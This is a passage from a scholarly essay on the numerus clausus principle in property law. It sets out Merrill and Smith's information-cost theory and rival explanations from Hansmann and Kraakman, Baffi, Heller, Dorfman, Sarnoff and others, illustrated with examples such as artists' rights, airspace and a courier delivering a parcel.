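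The prediction needs a qualification, because a registry can make an unusual right easy to find without making it easier to understand. Merrill and Smith say of digital content that notice is arguably easier to provide, if not to process. With scanned deeds in a registry, buyers might avoid a trip to the archive but still have to pay a lawyer to explain unfamiliar language.

Merrill and Smith assumed the cost curves in their model rather than measuring them. They claim that a closed list comes closer to the best number of forms than either complete regimentation or complete freedom would, but not that any particular number is best or that the common-law list is ideal. Even this claim is hard to judge without data. If people who were free to invent rights mostly stuck to familiar ones, complete freedom might produce only slightly too many forms. A closed list, meanwhile, starts with the number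 of forms inherited from the past, which could be too high or too low.

### Would notice be enough?

Epstein thinks protecting strangers to a title is the only good reason to limit the interests people can create, and that trusts and public records do this cleanly. He argues that an owner who could keep his land can also give it away on any terms he likes, and a recipient who dislikes the terms can refuse. One person owned the whole interest before the grant, so Epstein sees no harm to outsiders. He would abolish the rule against perpetuities, which limits how far into the future an owner can control property.

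Merrill and Smith reply that this leaves out people like E and F. A public record can tell strangers that a right exists, but someone still has to read and understand it, and searching land records can be slow and error-prone. Even the parties to an ordinary contract sometimes keep a clause simple so that neither has to search it for traps, but strangers reading a registry cannot negotiate the wording. If some titles contain oddities, people have to read all titles more carefully, and the person who created the oddity does not bear that burden.

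This reply works better for watches than for land. Few things apart from land and cars can be registered, so F has no record to consult. A buyer of land has to check the record for his own parcel anyway. A strange right on someone else's land adds little to that work, and if he finds one on his own parcel, he can offer a lower price, as Epstein would expect. Outsiders' costs are then mainly what lawyers and lenders spend preparing for unfamiliar rights, and nobody in this debate has estimated that amount.

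### Would people standardise without being told to?

Property forms, like telephones, may become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. An owner who hopes to sell has good reason to choose a form that buyers know, so the law may not need to require standard forms.

Merrill and Smith agree that owners will choose standard terms where resale matters most. A company that issues shares to the public, for example, will do so because investors pay less for unfamiliar terms. But families and small businesses may care more about keeping property in a particular group. Royal Whiton, who wanted his land to stay on the father's side, was presumably thinking of his family. On this theory, even if only one owner in a hundred creates unusual terms, buyers have to check the other owners' property for them too.

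Merrill and Smith distinguish this problem from the loss of an ordinary member of a network. An American firm that sells by the kilogram may lose customers, but it confuses few people. If it sells by a "pound" that weighs 1.2 pounds, buyers have to check what every seller means by a pound. They suggest that the same reasoning explains why it is a crime in England and Wales to deface a banknote but not to destroy one.

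Schroeder and Carlson object that a false pound is simply fraud. The example seems to support a narrower rule than the closed list. A law could fix the content of every named form, so that nobody could call a Monday right "full ownership", and still let people create new rights under new names. German lawyers would call that *Typenfixierung* without *Typenzwang*. That rule would deal with the false pound, but F would still have to ask whether E's watch was subject to one of the new rights.

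Private parties might also set the standards. A trade association could certify that a title contained nothing unusual, or a seller could guarantee it. Merrill and Smith doubt this would work well outside markets like the stock market. Each owner would gain little from the standard, and for most goods a certificate would cost more than it was worth. Buyers would have to find out which private standard applied. The state would also have to protect the certifier's mark against imitators, much as it protects trademarks.

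They point out that even private lighthouses depended on governments to enforce their monopolies and set their charges. Miners in the American West ran their own systems of claims for a time, but found them insecure and sought government help.

Merrill and Smith also treat the spread of the closed list as indirect evidence that the state does this job better. This evidence is weak because legal systems copy one another, and a widespread rule can have causes unrelated to its benefits, such as the Crown revenue that Pomeroy emphasises.

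### Could contracts do the same work?

The closed list of property rights hardly matters if contracts can do whatever an invented right would have done. A developer who wants every house on an estate to stay beige can use a recognised servitude. He can also make each buyer promise to keep the house beige and to get the same two promises from the next buyer, and this chain of promises might hold for generations.

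But an owner cannot sign a contract with everyone who might trespass, so Merrill and Smith conclude that contracts cannot replace rights in rem. This answers the claim that property is obsolete, but it does not show that the list of property forms has to be short. If the law enforced a right to a watch on Mondays, thieves would have to respect that right without signing anything.

Their better argument is that contract law becomes more standardised when outsiders are involved. Someone who buys a right under a contract generally takes the seller's place, however unusual the contract is. Complicated forms of ownership, such as a right to the contract after another person's death, do not seem to exist for contracts. The rules for goods entrusted to someone else follow the same pattern. If Ruth leaves her piano with a dealer for repair and the dealer sells it, an ordinary customer who did not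 know it was hers gets good title under American commercial law. The customer can rely on that rule without reading Ruth's agreement with the dealer.

In the model, the best number of forms is higher for contracts than for property, because a short list of permitted contracts would frustrate far more people than a short list of property forms. Merrill and Smith only suspect that this pattern holds across contract law, and they leave the point for others to examine.

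### Who should change the list

The numerus clausus principle leaves changes in property forms to the legislature. Merrill and Smith consider this an advantage, because strangers can find out about a new statute more easily than about a new line of court decisions. Chang and Smith write that this reliance on the legislature makes the principle look at first like the opposite of spontaneous order.

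A statute usually states a new rule in one short text, while lawyers have to piece together a judge-made rule from opinions full of qualifications and dissents. The statute applies throughout the state or country, but an intermediate court's ruling may bind only one district. A legislature can also decide at one sitting who may hold a new right, how long it lasts and what happens to existing holders. Courts answer only the questions that litigants bring them, and may need decades to settle the same points. Because statutes are hard to pass, they also change less often, so what people learn about them stays true for longer.

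Legislatures can protect people who relied on the old rules better than courts can. Dower, for example, gave a widow a life estate in a third of her husband's land. When American legislatures abolished dower, they could confine the change to future widows, and they typically gave surviving spouses outright ownership of a share of the estate. A court that abolished dower would presumably have taken it from widows already living on the income.

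Early scholars of law and economics would have disagreed with this preference for legislatures, because interest groups lobby legislators and so they trusted judges more. Merrill and Smith reply that new property forms give interest groups little to lobby for. A law that permits condominiums enriches nobody until someone invests in building them, and a legislature that abolishes valuable existing rights may have to compensate the owners.

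They add that interest groups can also win in court. Judges in Tennessee, among others, recognised a celebrity's right of publicity after litigation over Elvis Presley's image. The right benefited the Presley estate and Nashville's recording artists, while consumers in other states paid much of the cost. Merrill and Smith still concede that the choice between courts and legislatures has no definite answer.

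Merrill and Smith's argument is strongest against a judge who invents a form nobody has heard of, and weaker where people already follow a custom. If everyone in a trade already knows the custom, a judge who enforces it may add very little to what strangers have to find out. Chang and Smith report that courts in several jurisdictions have let property customs create new forms despite a strict civil code, and they offer a more general version of the theory to cover such cases.

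## Rival explanations of the closed list

Merrill and Smith report that Bernard Rudden, an English scholar of comparative law, had already looked for an economic reason for the closed list in 1987. He considered several possible reasons, including the burden on strangers of finding out what a right contains, but found none good enough and concluded that the rationale for the rule was still a mystery. One difficulty was that people could get the effect of an unusual property right by contract, so a short list of property forms would do little to reduce that burden.

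Rudden also observed that every non-feudal legal system he knew had fewer than a dozen sorts of property right, which is a reason to keep looking for an explanation. Render (2013), in *Complexity in Property*, turns this into a test for any theory. The theory must explain why the law forbids new forms instead of merely offering standard ones, why nearly every legal system does this, and why they do it for property and not for contracts. The last part is the hardest, because most of the claimed benefits of the closed list would be welcome in contract law too.

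Render's own answer is close to Merrill and Smith's. She thinks that if people could customise property, it would soon become too complicated to understand, let alone enforce. She traces the American housing collapse of 2007 largely to people who underestimated how dangerous complexity is in rights that change hands easily. But American law already had its short list of property forms by then, so the example also shows how much complexity people can build on top of standard forms.

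### Checking what a seller says

Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *Property, Contract, and Verifiability*, agree that outsiders' information costs matter, but they use Merrill and Smith's own comparison with language to argue against them. Adding a word to a language doesn't make the other words harder to understand. If Ruth is selling Clara full ownership and both know what "fee simple" means, it doesn't matter to them that lawyers also have the term "fee tail" for land that must pass down a family line. Nobody has to use or even mention the unpopular forms.

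Hansmann and Kraakman think the main problem is verification. Clara may understand Ruth perfectly and still not know whether Ruth is telling the truth. When several people hold rights in one thing, each needs a way to verify what the others believe they hold, and so does a judge if there is a dispute. The parties to a contract can use their signatures as evidence, but a later buyer has not signed it.

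Their main example is the artist's right of integrity, which lets an artist stop later owners from altering or destroying a work. Suppose Nora, a sculptor, sells a bronze to Paul and keeps this right. Paul sells it to Quentin without mentioning her. Quentin cannot discover Nora's right by examining the bronze. He wants to saw off an arm to make the sculpture fit in his hall. Nora could not make sure that Quentin knew about her right, and a judge cannot tell what Paul told him.

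The simplest rule would be that whoever has the bronze owns it completely. This would be clear and easy to administer, but it would prevent leases and mortgages, since the landlord and the bank do not have possession. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore compare other rules, several of which were in use for the right of integrity when they wrote.

| Rule | Does Nora's right bind Quentin? | Where it applied |
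|---|---|---|
| Nora can keep the right only by contract | Only if he promised to respect it | Most American states before 1990 |
| Nora always has the right and cannot sign it away | Yes | France |
| Nora has the right but can waive it for one owner and one alteration | Yes, unless she gave him a waiver | Italy |
| Nora has the right unless she signs a standard waiver, which passes with the work | Yes, unless she signed one | England, and the United States from 1990 |
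| Nora can put a standard mark on the bronze | Yes, if it bears the mark | No known example |
| Nora can enter the right in a public registry | Yes, whether or not he looked | Hypothetical |

The rules put the burden on different people. Under the first, Nora has to do most of the work. Like the developer with the beige houses, she needs a chain of promises from one owner to the next. In the early 1970s a New York lawyer, Robert Projansky, promoted a similar contract that was meant to give artists a share of the price whenever a work was resold. A registry would be much easier for Nora, but somebody would have to run it, and everyone who buys art would have to search it, including people who buy from artists with no interest in the right.

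Some invented figures show how the choice depends on demand. Suppose a registry costs $50,000 a year to run and 10,000 buyers each spend $5 a year searching it, for a total of $100,000. Suppose also that the right is worth $400 a year to each artist who wants it, net of any loss to the people who buy that artist's work. If 100 artists want the right, it is worth $40,000 a year, which is less than the registry costs. If 1,000 want it, it is worth $400,000, and the registry is worth having. On this view, the law leaves a right off the list when too few people would use it to justify the cost of a reliable way of checking it. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that American law was slow to recognise time-shares in land because demand was low. The land registries already existed, so checking would have cost little more.

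As Rudden points out, Nora can use a chain of contracts to get something like a property right, and Hansmann and Kraakman regard the difference between contract and property as one of degree. But the chain is expensive to maintain and fails if one owner forgets to bind the next, so it still matters whether the law offers her an easier way.

Unlike Merrill and Smith's model, their account also implies that once buyers can reliably check for one kind of right, the law should let people vary its content freely, because a buyer who has to ask anyway loses little by hearing an unusual answer. Hansmann and Kraakman find that the law usually recognises a broad class of rights, such as servitudes or leases, and lets people settle the details. In the United States, a lender who takes a claim on a company's equipment registers little more than the names and a description of the equipment. The detailed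 terms stay in the loan contract, and a buyer has to ask for them. Ancient Greek lenders put a stone on mortgaged land, from which a buyer could learn of the mortgage but presumably not its terms. In the published version of the article, *Property, Contract, and Verification* (2002), they conclude that the restrictions exist to help people verify ownership and not to standardise rights.

Merrill and Smith's answer, that somebody who finds a right still has to read and understand it, applies here too. The disagreement is about whether it is harder to find a right or to work out what it means. The loan registry suggests that buyers can cope with unusual terms once they know where to look, though most people who search it are presumably lenders and lawyers.

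Hansmann and Kraakman go too far when they write that none of the rights on the civil-law list has precisely defined content. The German pledge and the English wartime lease are counterexamples, because in each case the law refuses a term that both parties may want.

Courts have also refused to enforce rights that the buyer knew about. Hansmann and Kraakman see no good reason for this, since a buyer who ignores a known right is taking advantage. Baffi, in *The Efficiency Function of the Numerus Clausus Principle of Property Rights*, uses the later history of *Tulk v Moxhay* against them. From 1882, English courts made clear that a restriction on land would not bind a later buyer, even one who knew about it, unless it protected other land. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that such a restriction is easier to verify, because a buyer can look at the neighbouring land. Baffi points out that France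 and Italy have the same requirement despite their public land records, and that many restrictions that satisfy it are invisible, such as an Italian landowner's duty not to open a hotel that competes with the one next door.

One of Hansmann and Kraakman's examples also supports Merrill and Smith's rival explanation. If a supplier sells a company a machine on credit and registers a claim on the machine, American law ranks that claim ahead of earlier lenders' claims, even a registered claim on everything the company will ever buy. The company cannot promise an earlier lender that it will give no future supplier priority, although such a promise would be easy to register. Hansmann and Kraakman defend this restriction because it saves every other supplier from searching the registry for a promise that few companies would want to make. Merrill and Smith make the same argument about Monday rights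 in watches.

### Too many vetoes

Another economic explanation concerns divided ownership rather than what strangers know. The American property scholar Michael Heller uses the term "anticommons" for a situation in which too many people can each forbid the use of a resource. People may leave the resource unused because they cannot get everyone's consent, whereas they tend to overuse a commons, where nobody can keep the others out. Merrill and Smith report that Heller cites the numerus clausus as one of the rules that stop ownership from breaking up in this way.

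Baffi gives the example of a block of flats in which each owner can stop the others from using their flats for business. Suppose one owner wants to turn a flat into a small hotel, which would add $100,000 to its value and cost each of twenty neighbours $2,000 in noise and disturbance. The neighbours would lose $40,000 in total, leaving a net gain of $60,000 to share. But the owner needs all twenty neighbours to sign, and any of them can hold out for most of the $60,000. If two of them do, the flat stays as it is, although everyone could have gained.

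Merrill and Smith point out that the closed list limits the types of right but not the number of holders. If its purpose were to prevent fragmentation, we would expect the law to limit how many people can hold rights in one thing. Yet any number of people can own a watch together, and an owner can divide land into tiny parcels. Whether a court treats a "lease for life" as a life estate or a tenancy at will, there is one landlord and one tenant. Other rules deal with fragmentation more directly. A co-owner can ask a court for partition, which divides the property or its sale price among the owners, and the government can buy out holdouts by compulsory purchase.

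A defender of Heller could reply that the law tolerates large numbers of co-owners because each can demand partition, while the owner of the flat has no such way out. On this view, the list may restrict only vetoes that are hard to escape. But this doesn't fit the law of servitudes either. Baffi compared English, American, French, Italian and German law and found that all allow many servitudes on the same piece of land. He suggests that the rules date from farming economies in which land rarely changed its use, so lawmakers had little reason to worry about vetoes. If he is right, the anticommons may be a good reason to have a closed list today, but it was not why legal systems adopted one.

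Hansmann and Kraakman describe a related problem that arises on resale. When Paul sells the bronze, he will take the best offer even if Nora will find the new owner hard to deal with, because he gets the price and the extra trouble is hers. If he sells shares in it to five people, she has to deal with all five. The parties can allow for this when they first divide the rights, but it makes divided property less valuable, so there is less reason for the law to provide a way of verifying divided rights.

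### Rights that lose their value

Baffi rejects both the information-cost theory and the anticommons theory as explanations of the law he surveyed. English law, for example, lets someone who owns no neighbouring land hold a right to take fish or timber from another person's land, but not a right of way across it, even though a buyer would find the right of way no harder to understand. American law readily allows rights for railways and power lines but, on Baffi's account, not similar rights for hunting or camping. Merrill and Smith could reply that they set out to explain why the list is short and never claimed to derive each entry, though a theory with that narrower aim is easier to satisfy than one that specifies where the limit should be.

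Baffi's own theory is that the law allows rights that are likely to stay worthwhile when the land changes hands. Suppose Ruth promises her neighbour to keep her fence painted green. This costs Ruth $100 a year and is worth $300 a year to the neighbour, so the arrangement makes sense between them. The neighbour then sells to someone who values the green fence at only $20 a year. If the promise were a property right, Ruth's successor, Clara, would have to keep spending $100 a year to give the new neighbour a benefit worth $20.

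Clara could offer to buy her release, and any price between $20 and $100 a year would leave both of them better off. But she can buy it from only one person, and he can sell it only to her, so they may haggle over the price until the deal fails. Clara cannot stop painting and pay compensation instead, because courts protect property rights by ordering people to comply. The law therefore requires a servitude to benefit the land itself, since that kind of benefit will probably matter to the next owner too. This explains *Hill v Tupper* better than information costs do. An exclusive right to hire out pleasure boats is easy to understand, but it is worth little to a later holder who doesn't want to run a boating business.

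The theory works less well for leases. The wartime lease and its fifty-year substitute are worth nearly the same to both sides and will keep or lose their value together, but English courts refused only the first. Baffi also confines his argument to rights to use land, which leaves out mortgages and movable goods.

### Reasons other than cost

Several legal scholars think the closed list would have a purpose even if people could learn about property rights without effort. Davidson (2008), in *Standardization and Pluralism in Property Law*, describes the standard forms as a platform for regulation. In his view, property law serves several goals that often conflict, and lawmakers settle the conflicts by deciding what each form contains. They need standard forms to have something definite to regulate.

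Residential leases illustrate the idea. Merrill and Smith note that American reforms of landlord and tenant law were often based on housing codes, and that tenants typically could not waive the new protections. A duty to keep a flat fit to live in protects the tenant but does little to help a stranger learn what the lease contains. If landlords could create a right that gave the same possession under another name, they might escape the duty, and the legislature would have to extend the law to each new right.

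Davidson can therefore explain why so many forms have compulsory terms that have nothing to do with making them easy to understand. He has more trouble with Render's question about contracts, because legislatures also regulate employment and consumer credit in detail without a closed list of permitted contracts. Render objects more generally that a closed list could be equally useful elsewhere for nearly any purpose it might serve in property, including balancing conflicting values.

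Hanoch Dagan sees the forms as social institutions. Render quotes his view that the law "reflects and shapes" social values through these forms. A trust and a co-owned family home, for example, involve different expectations of how people should treat each other, and people can tell from a recognised form which expectations apply. Some critics on the left accept that the forms shape relationships but dislike the result. Merrill and Smith cite a property textbook's criticism that the forms push people into ready-made social roles.

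A theory based on shared values has to explain why societies with such different values all have a closed list. Davidson raises this difficulty, and his account partly avoids it because the same platform can carry different values in different countries. Dagan's account also seems to need the law only to offer the standard forms, not to forbid others. A couple could still rely on the usual meaning of co-ownership even if the law allowed their neighbours to invent something else.

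Dorfman (2010), in *Property and Collective Undertaking*, offers an explanation that covers the prohibition on inventing new types of property right. A new type creates obligations for people who never agreed to it, so whoever invents one is in effect legislating. Dorfman argues that private individuals have no authority to do this, and that it must come from democratic self-government. Contracts need no such rule because the parties consent to their own obligations.

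Dorfman's argument and the information-cost theory lead to different predictions. If every stranger could learn exactly what any right contained, instantly and for free, Merrill and Smith would expect the list to grow much longer. Dorfman would expect no change, because knowing about an obligation is not the same as having a say in it. His theory also fits Vargas Weil's observation that private parties have less power to create duties for everyone than for later owners.

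The history fits Dorfman's argument less well. When Lord Brougham decided *Keppell v Bailey* in 1834, most English adults could not vote. In 1848, Lord Cottenham, an unelected judge, started a new property form in *Tulk v Moxhay*. Dorfman's argument may show what would make the rule legitimate today without explaining why courts adopted it. His argument also depends on a sharper line between contract and property than exists. As Hansmann and Kraakman point out, someone who deliberately interferes with other people's contract can be liable, so two people can create some obligations for outsiders by private agreement, whatever its terms. But outsiders have to avoid only deliberate interference, which is a much lighter burden than a duty to keep off someone's property.

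Anna di Robilant also connects the closed list with democracy, but she focuses on how the public chooses which forms to have. Joseph Singer, whom Render cites, judges features of property law such as the closed list by how well they support democratic values. On that approach, a form could be clear to every buyer and still not deserve a place on the list, as with the feudal rights that French reformers wanted to abolish.

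### Costs that owners pay only once

Schroeder and Carlson are the most hostile critics of the information-cost theory, and their doubts about the watch example are only part of a wider attack. They object first to the theory's starting point. In *Making Coasean Property More Coasean*, Merrill and Smith (2011) imagine a world in which bargaining and information are free, an idea they take from the economist Ronald Coase. They argue that the form of property would not affect how efficiently resources were used in that world, so the form of property must have something to do with the costs of the real world.

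Schroeder and Carlson, who follow the philosopher Hegel, object that people can't make contracts about things until somebody owns them, so people could never have chosen property over contract to save effort. They also think the theory neglects what ownership allows people to do. When Ruth signs a deed, she is changing who owns the house, not just reporting it. But this dispute is mostly about why property exists. Someone could agree with Hegel about that and still think a short list of forms saves buyers work.

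They then turn to a model of communication that Smith developed after the 2000 article. In the model, a person can use a given amount of effort to tell a few people a lot or many people a little. Contracts can contain detailed terms because only the parties have to work through them, while property reaches everyone and has to be as simple as "keep off". Owners who ignore the effort of their audience will send too much information, as senders of junk email do, and rules such as the numerus clausus limit how much they send.

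Schroeder and Carlson's main objection is that the model treats a sunk cost, which someone has already paid and cannot recover, as a marginal cost, which arises each time someone does a little more of something. Once Ruth has bought her house and its boundaries are settled, she doesn't have to tell anyone anything to remain the owner. Passersby already know to stay out of other people's gardens. In the model, an owner can gain by sending more messages to more people, but Schroeder and Carlson cannot see why repeating "keep off" would make land more valuable, or who the extra listeners would be if everyone already knows.

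They also question the economics behind Smith's curves. A watchmaker may choose between more labour and more materials because both go into the same watches, but a contract and a property right are different products, so comparing the cost of the two messages doesn't show why anyone would choose one over the other. And "keep off" may not be a small message, since it stands for every use of the land that the owner keeps for herself.

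Another of their arguments comes from the law of trespass. If boundaries were signals, they reason, a person who could not have known about a boundary should have a defence, but trespassers are usually liable even for an honest mistake. This argument is weaker than it looks, because strict liability may be a way of making strangers find out where a boundary is.

Smith had already accepted much of what they say about passers-by. Schroeder and Carlson quote him as writing that people need to know only that a thing isn't theirs to know that they must keep out, and Hansmann and Kraakman say the same. The cost of learning that rule is mostly sunk, as Sarnoff also argues, although each new generation has to learn it. Merrill and Smith considered such costs in their 2000 article, noting that a rarely used form has fewer uses over which to spread the fixed cost of setting it up and learning about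 it. Hansmann and Kraakman give much the same reason for leaving unpopular rights off the list.

Schroeder and Carlson go further and deny that the numerus clausus exists as a rule. Judges seldom mention it, but Holmes's opinion in *Johnson v. Whiton* seems to contain something like it.

Schroeder and Carlson's complaint that the theory neglects transfer is fair to Smith's later model, in which the owner does little except keep people out. It is less fair to the 2000 article, which is largely about people who might buy a watch. Schroeder and Carlson say that an owner who decides to sell has moved from property to contract, and that a transfer needs little information. Ruth could write "this house now belongs to Clara" on a napkin, sign it and hand it over. They concede that the costs rise when a buyer is paying and does not trust the seller's account of the title, but most house sales meet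 both conditions. Whether the cost belongs to property or contract law, Clara has to pay for a check of Ruth's title, and whoever buys from Clara will have to pay for another.

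## What a stranger must know to avoid trespassing

Unlike a buyer, someone who only walks past Clara's house doesn't have to check her title. He can follow the exclusion rule, which requires everyone to keep off a thing unless its owner consents.

James Penner gives the example of a walk through a car park. One car belongs to a driver who is still paying off a loan, another is leased and a third is hired. A woman crossing the car park can't tell which is which, and doesn't need to, because she must not take or damage any of them. *Property as the Law of Things* (Smith 2012) adds that she doesn't need to know what the owners use their cars for or whether they are good people. If she scratches the hire car, she is as liable as if the driver owned it.

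Smith describes this effect as information hiding. The rule protects the owner whether he wants to drive the car, lend it or let it rust, and strangers don't have to learn which. If each car instead had its own list of permitted acts, people might be allowed to lean on the red one but not the blue one, and anyone crossing the car park would have to read every list.

### Property in modules

Smith explains information hiding through modularity. A modular system consists of parts that affect each other only at a few fixed points of contact. A mechanic, for example, can usually change a car's brakes without thinking about the fuel injection. Smith also borrows an example from Carliss Baldwin, who writes about organisations. In it, a team of smiths makes an iron pothook for a team of cooks. The cooks must specify the hook's size and strength, and the smiths must deliver it. Neither team needs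 to know how the other works, and the smiths can change their methods without telling the cooks.

A house can work in the same way. If Clara changes her mortgage, the postman doesn't have to hear about it.

The separation is never complete, because smells and noise cross boundaries. The law therefore adds rules about particular uses, which Smith calls governance. An earlier draft paper, *Modularity in Property, Intellectual Property, and Organizations* (Smith 2009), compares the costs of exclusion and governance. A fence cheaply stops most theft and trespass, but it can't set a noise limit. A rule about noise can, but somebody has to define the activity and measure it. Smith therefore expects the law to start with exclusion and add rules about uses only where the stakes are high.

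Merrill welcomes the idea of modules but doubts that any comparison with a structure can fully explain property. Such a comparison shows how the pieces fit together, but not why owners work to make them more valuable. The right to exclude lets an owner manage a thing and keep what it yields, which Merrill considers even more important than saving strangers effort. This limits how much of property law information costs can explain, but it doesn't affect Smith's claim that strangers find the exclusion rule easy to follow.

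### Learning a rule and applying it

Sarnoff disputes that claim. He accepts that "keep off unless the owner consents" has a low learning cost, the burden of finding out what a rule says. But people also face an application cost, the burden of finding out whether a particular act would break the rule. "Drive safely" and "stop at a red light" are equally easy to learn. A driver can see whether a light is red, but to know whether she is driving safely she has to judge the traffic and her own speed. Similarly, shoppers can read the value stamped on a coin, but they would need scales if its value depended on the weight of its metal.

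People normally learn a rule once but apply it every time they act. Suppose a simple rule takes one hour to learn and one minute to apply, while a detailed rule takes three hours to learn and ten seconds to apply. The detailed rule takes two more hours to learn but saves fifty seconds per use, so it saves time overall for anyone who uses it more than 144 times. A courier who makes a hundred deliveries a day would reach that number on the second day. Someone who needs the rule once a year would be better off with the simple one, and Sarnoff accepts that a very specific rule may not be worth the effort of learning.

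In his view, the easiest rules to apply depend on facts that people know because they chose them. A driver who overtakes knows that he is overtaking, so he can obey a ban on overtaking without investigating. The exclusion rule depends on where the boundary runs and what the owner has consented to. People may or may not know these facts, depending on what they are doing.

Sarnoff applies this argument only to people who might trespass, not to buyers. He suspects that Merrill and Smith focused on learning costs because their early work dealt with buyers, who want to know what rights they would get but rarely risk infringing them.

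### Where the line runs

The exclusion rule is short, but the boundaries it relies on can be very complicated. Sarnoff quotes an 1812 deed from Hartford, Connecticut, whose boundary runs from a heap of stones to a marked birch, round a swamp and past the stump of "the big hemlock tree where Philo Blake killed the bear". He argues that such boundaries suit people on foot, who choose where they walk and can see a stump but not a line on a surveyor's grid. Regular grids suit buyers better, and scholars have linked them to more active land markets. Walkers and buyers may therefore need different boundaries. But a stump helps a walker only if he knows that it marks a boundary, and for most passers-by a fence is more useful than either system.

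The exclusion rule works much less well for pilots. At common law a landowner also owned the air above the land, and in 1925 a Montana court found that a man had trespassed by firing a shotgun over someone's house and cattle. Early pilots had no practical way to obey this rule, because from thousands of feet up, at night or in cloud, they couldn't tell which side of a fence they were on. Congress eventually put the airspace under federal control, and aircraft above a set height no longer infringe the rights of the landowners below. Pilots could check their height with an altimeter, which came into use in 1929.

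Smith agrees that aircraft should be free to fly over land, but he thinks such exceptions solve a problem while making property less modular. Sarnoff thinks the exception reduces what strangers need to know, and he seems to be right. Only pilots have to learn the rule about height, and they no longer need to know the boundary of every field on their route.

The history is weaker evidence that lawmakers changed the rule to reduce the information strangers needed. Even with a perfect map, an airline would have had to buy permission from thousands of landowners, any of whom could refuse. Merrill and Smith have each given this as a reason for the change, and Sarnoff accepts that it was a separate advantage. If the old rule came back, airlines would still struggle to bargain with all those landowners, even though pilots now know exactly where they are from satellite navigation.

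Oil and gas caused a similar problem. A landowner normally owned the minerals under his land, which works for coal because it stays where it is. But oil and gas flow towards a well from neighbouring land, so a driller could not tell whose oil he was pumping. American courts adopted the "rule of capture", under which the owner of the well owns whatever comes out of it. The rule is easy to follow because a driller always knows where his well is, but it encouraged neighbours to race each other and drill too many wells.

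Courts partly solved this problem by making drillers liable for negligent waste, such as letting a well blow out so that gas escaped from under a neighbour's land. This duty is easy to learn, but a driller has to work out which methods are wasteful. States later set minimum distances between wells. Where plots were too small for that, states let one operator drill while the neighbours shared the costs and proceeds. These rules are longer, but a driller can obey them by choosing a permitted site.

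Sarnoff makes the same comparison between nuisance and zoning. Suppose Clara wants to open a bakery in her garden. Nuisance law requires her, roughly, to use her land without harming her neighbours. To comply, she would have to predict how far the smell and noise would travel, and whether a court would find the harm substantial and unreasonable. Whether she complies with a zoning rule that bans shops in her street, or buildings above two storeys, depends on things she decides herself.

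Under zoning, officials still have to predict the harm, and they may do it badly and forbid useful buildings. Some planning rules are also no easier to apply than nuisance. New York's landmarks law, for example, requires new work to be "appropriate", and developers spent forty years trying to build on one car park in Lower Manhattan.

### What the owner has agreed to

An owner's consent is often harder to discover than a boundary. Parked cars cause little trouble, because strangers seldom have a reason to get into one, and those who do usually get the key from the owner. But people also leave old chairs on the pavement for strangers to take, and a passer-by who sees a chair there can't tell by looking whether its owner meant to give it away.

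Sarnoff would let anyone take household goods left on the pavement, whatever the owner intended. He argues that this rule would make mistakes less likely, because owners who know it won't leave out things they want to keep. Under American law, abandonment formally depends on the owner's intent, which courts infer mainly from the owner's actions. Sarnoff found no reported cases about goods taken from the pavement, so the present rule seems to work well enough.

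A rule can make consent unnecessary. For example, a New York taxi driver generally may not refuse to take a passenger anywhere in the city, so someone who sees a marked taxi for hire can get in without first asking several drivers whether they will go to Brooklyn.

Sarnoff's best evidence that consent can be hard to discover comes from racial segregation. When American hotels and restaurants could turn away Black customers, travellers had to find out which ones would serve them. A guidebook, the *Green Book*, helped them do this from 1936 to 1966. It stopped appearing after civil rights laws required businesses to serve customers regardless of race. Sarnoff says that injustice was a far more important reason for those laws than information costs. But the fact that people kept producing the guidebook for thirty years shows that travellers had real difficulty getting this information.

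His argument is less convincing when applied to New Jersey, whose courts have limited owners' right to exclude more than any others in the United States. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court overturned the trespass conviction of a man who had handed out political literature at Princeton University, which had opened its campus to the public. A lower court later upheld similar convictions at the Stevens Institute of Technology, which had kept its campus private. In 1994 the Supreme Court allowed leafleting in large shopping malls. Sarnoff defends that decision by arguing that visitors can see the public using a mall for many purposes but cannot see that its owner objects to leaflets.

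However, a mall can put up a sign, and once a guard has asked someone to stop handing out leaflets, that person knows the owner's wishes. The court also let malls impose reasonable conditions, and Sarnoff concedes that these could vary enough to burden visitors.

Smith raised a similar objection about casinos. New Jersey does not let them exclude gamblers who count cards, although card counters know that casinos don't want them. Sarnoff replies that if casinos could enforce any house rule that gamblers generally knew, each gambler would have to find out what other gamblers knew. This is a good reason not to enforce unwritten rules, but it doesn't apply to rules posted at the entrance. How easily visitors can tell whether an owner consents depends partly on how clearly the owner announces it. This applies to automated visitors to a website as well as to people.

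### A parcel for the tenant

Suppose Clara bought Ruth's house jointly with her brother Daniel, and Ruth's tenant still lives there. A courier arrives with a parcel for the tenant. To avoid trespassing, the courier needs to know where the property begins, whether he may enter and whose permission counts.

Someone delivering a parcel to a house can see most of the boundary because there is a hedge and a gate. If the house shares a drive with its neighbour, the legal line may run invisibly down the middle, but he can usually deliver the parcel without knowing that.

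A courier has to infer consent. People generally take a path and a doorbell as permission to walk up and ring, and the tenant presumably wants the parcel she ordered, but he can't infer from either that he may go round to the back garden. A note on the door asking him to leave parcels in the shed would help, though he would have to trust that someone entitled to give permission wrote it. Sarnoff points out that visitors in general have to confirm where a permission came from as well as what it allows.

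The property form determines who can give permission. The *Restatement of Torts*, an American summary of the law that Sarnoff quotes, defines trespass as entering land in someone else's possession without the possessor's consent. A lease gives the tenant possession, so the courier can normally rely on her note without asking Clara or Daniel. If Clara rings and tells him to leave the parcel in the kitchen, her ownership alone does not entitle her to let him in. But if the landlords had kept the shed for themselves when they let the house, the tenant's note would not cover it, and the courier would have no way of knowing.

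If Clara and Daniel lived in the house themselves, either of them could normally let the courier in, because each co-owner is entitled to possess the whole house. But if Clara invited him in and Daniel told him to stay out, he would be wise to leave the parcel on the step, whether or not the law of co-ownership allowed him to enter.

The closed list makes it easier to know whose permission counts. Because every lease gives the tenant possession, a courier who knows someone is the tenant has a good idea of what that person can allow. If owners could invent new forms, Ruth might have given one person the right to live in the house and another the right to decide who could enter it on weekdays. Even then, most couriers would deal with whoever opened the door.

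The courier therefore gets most of his guidance from the exclusion rule, the hedge, and the customs about paths and doorbells. The closed list also stops owners from inventing duties for the general public, so he does not have to read a set of rules at each gate. Vargas Weil emphasises this restriction on owners.

But protecting the courier from unusual duties doesn't require a short list of ways to divide ownership. Smith argues that the numerus clausus spares everyone who must respect property from dealing with unusual rights. The argument holds for unusual duties to the public, but not for most unusual arrangements between owners. If the law let owners divide their property however they liked but kept the public's duty the same, the courier would notice a difference only when he needed to know who could let him in.

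## Surveys of property law across countries

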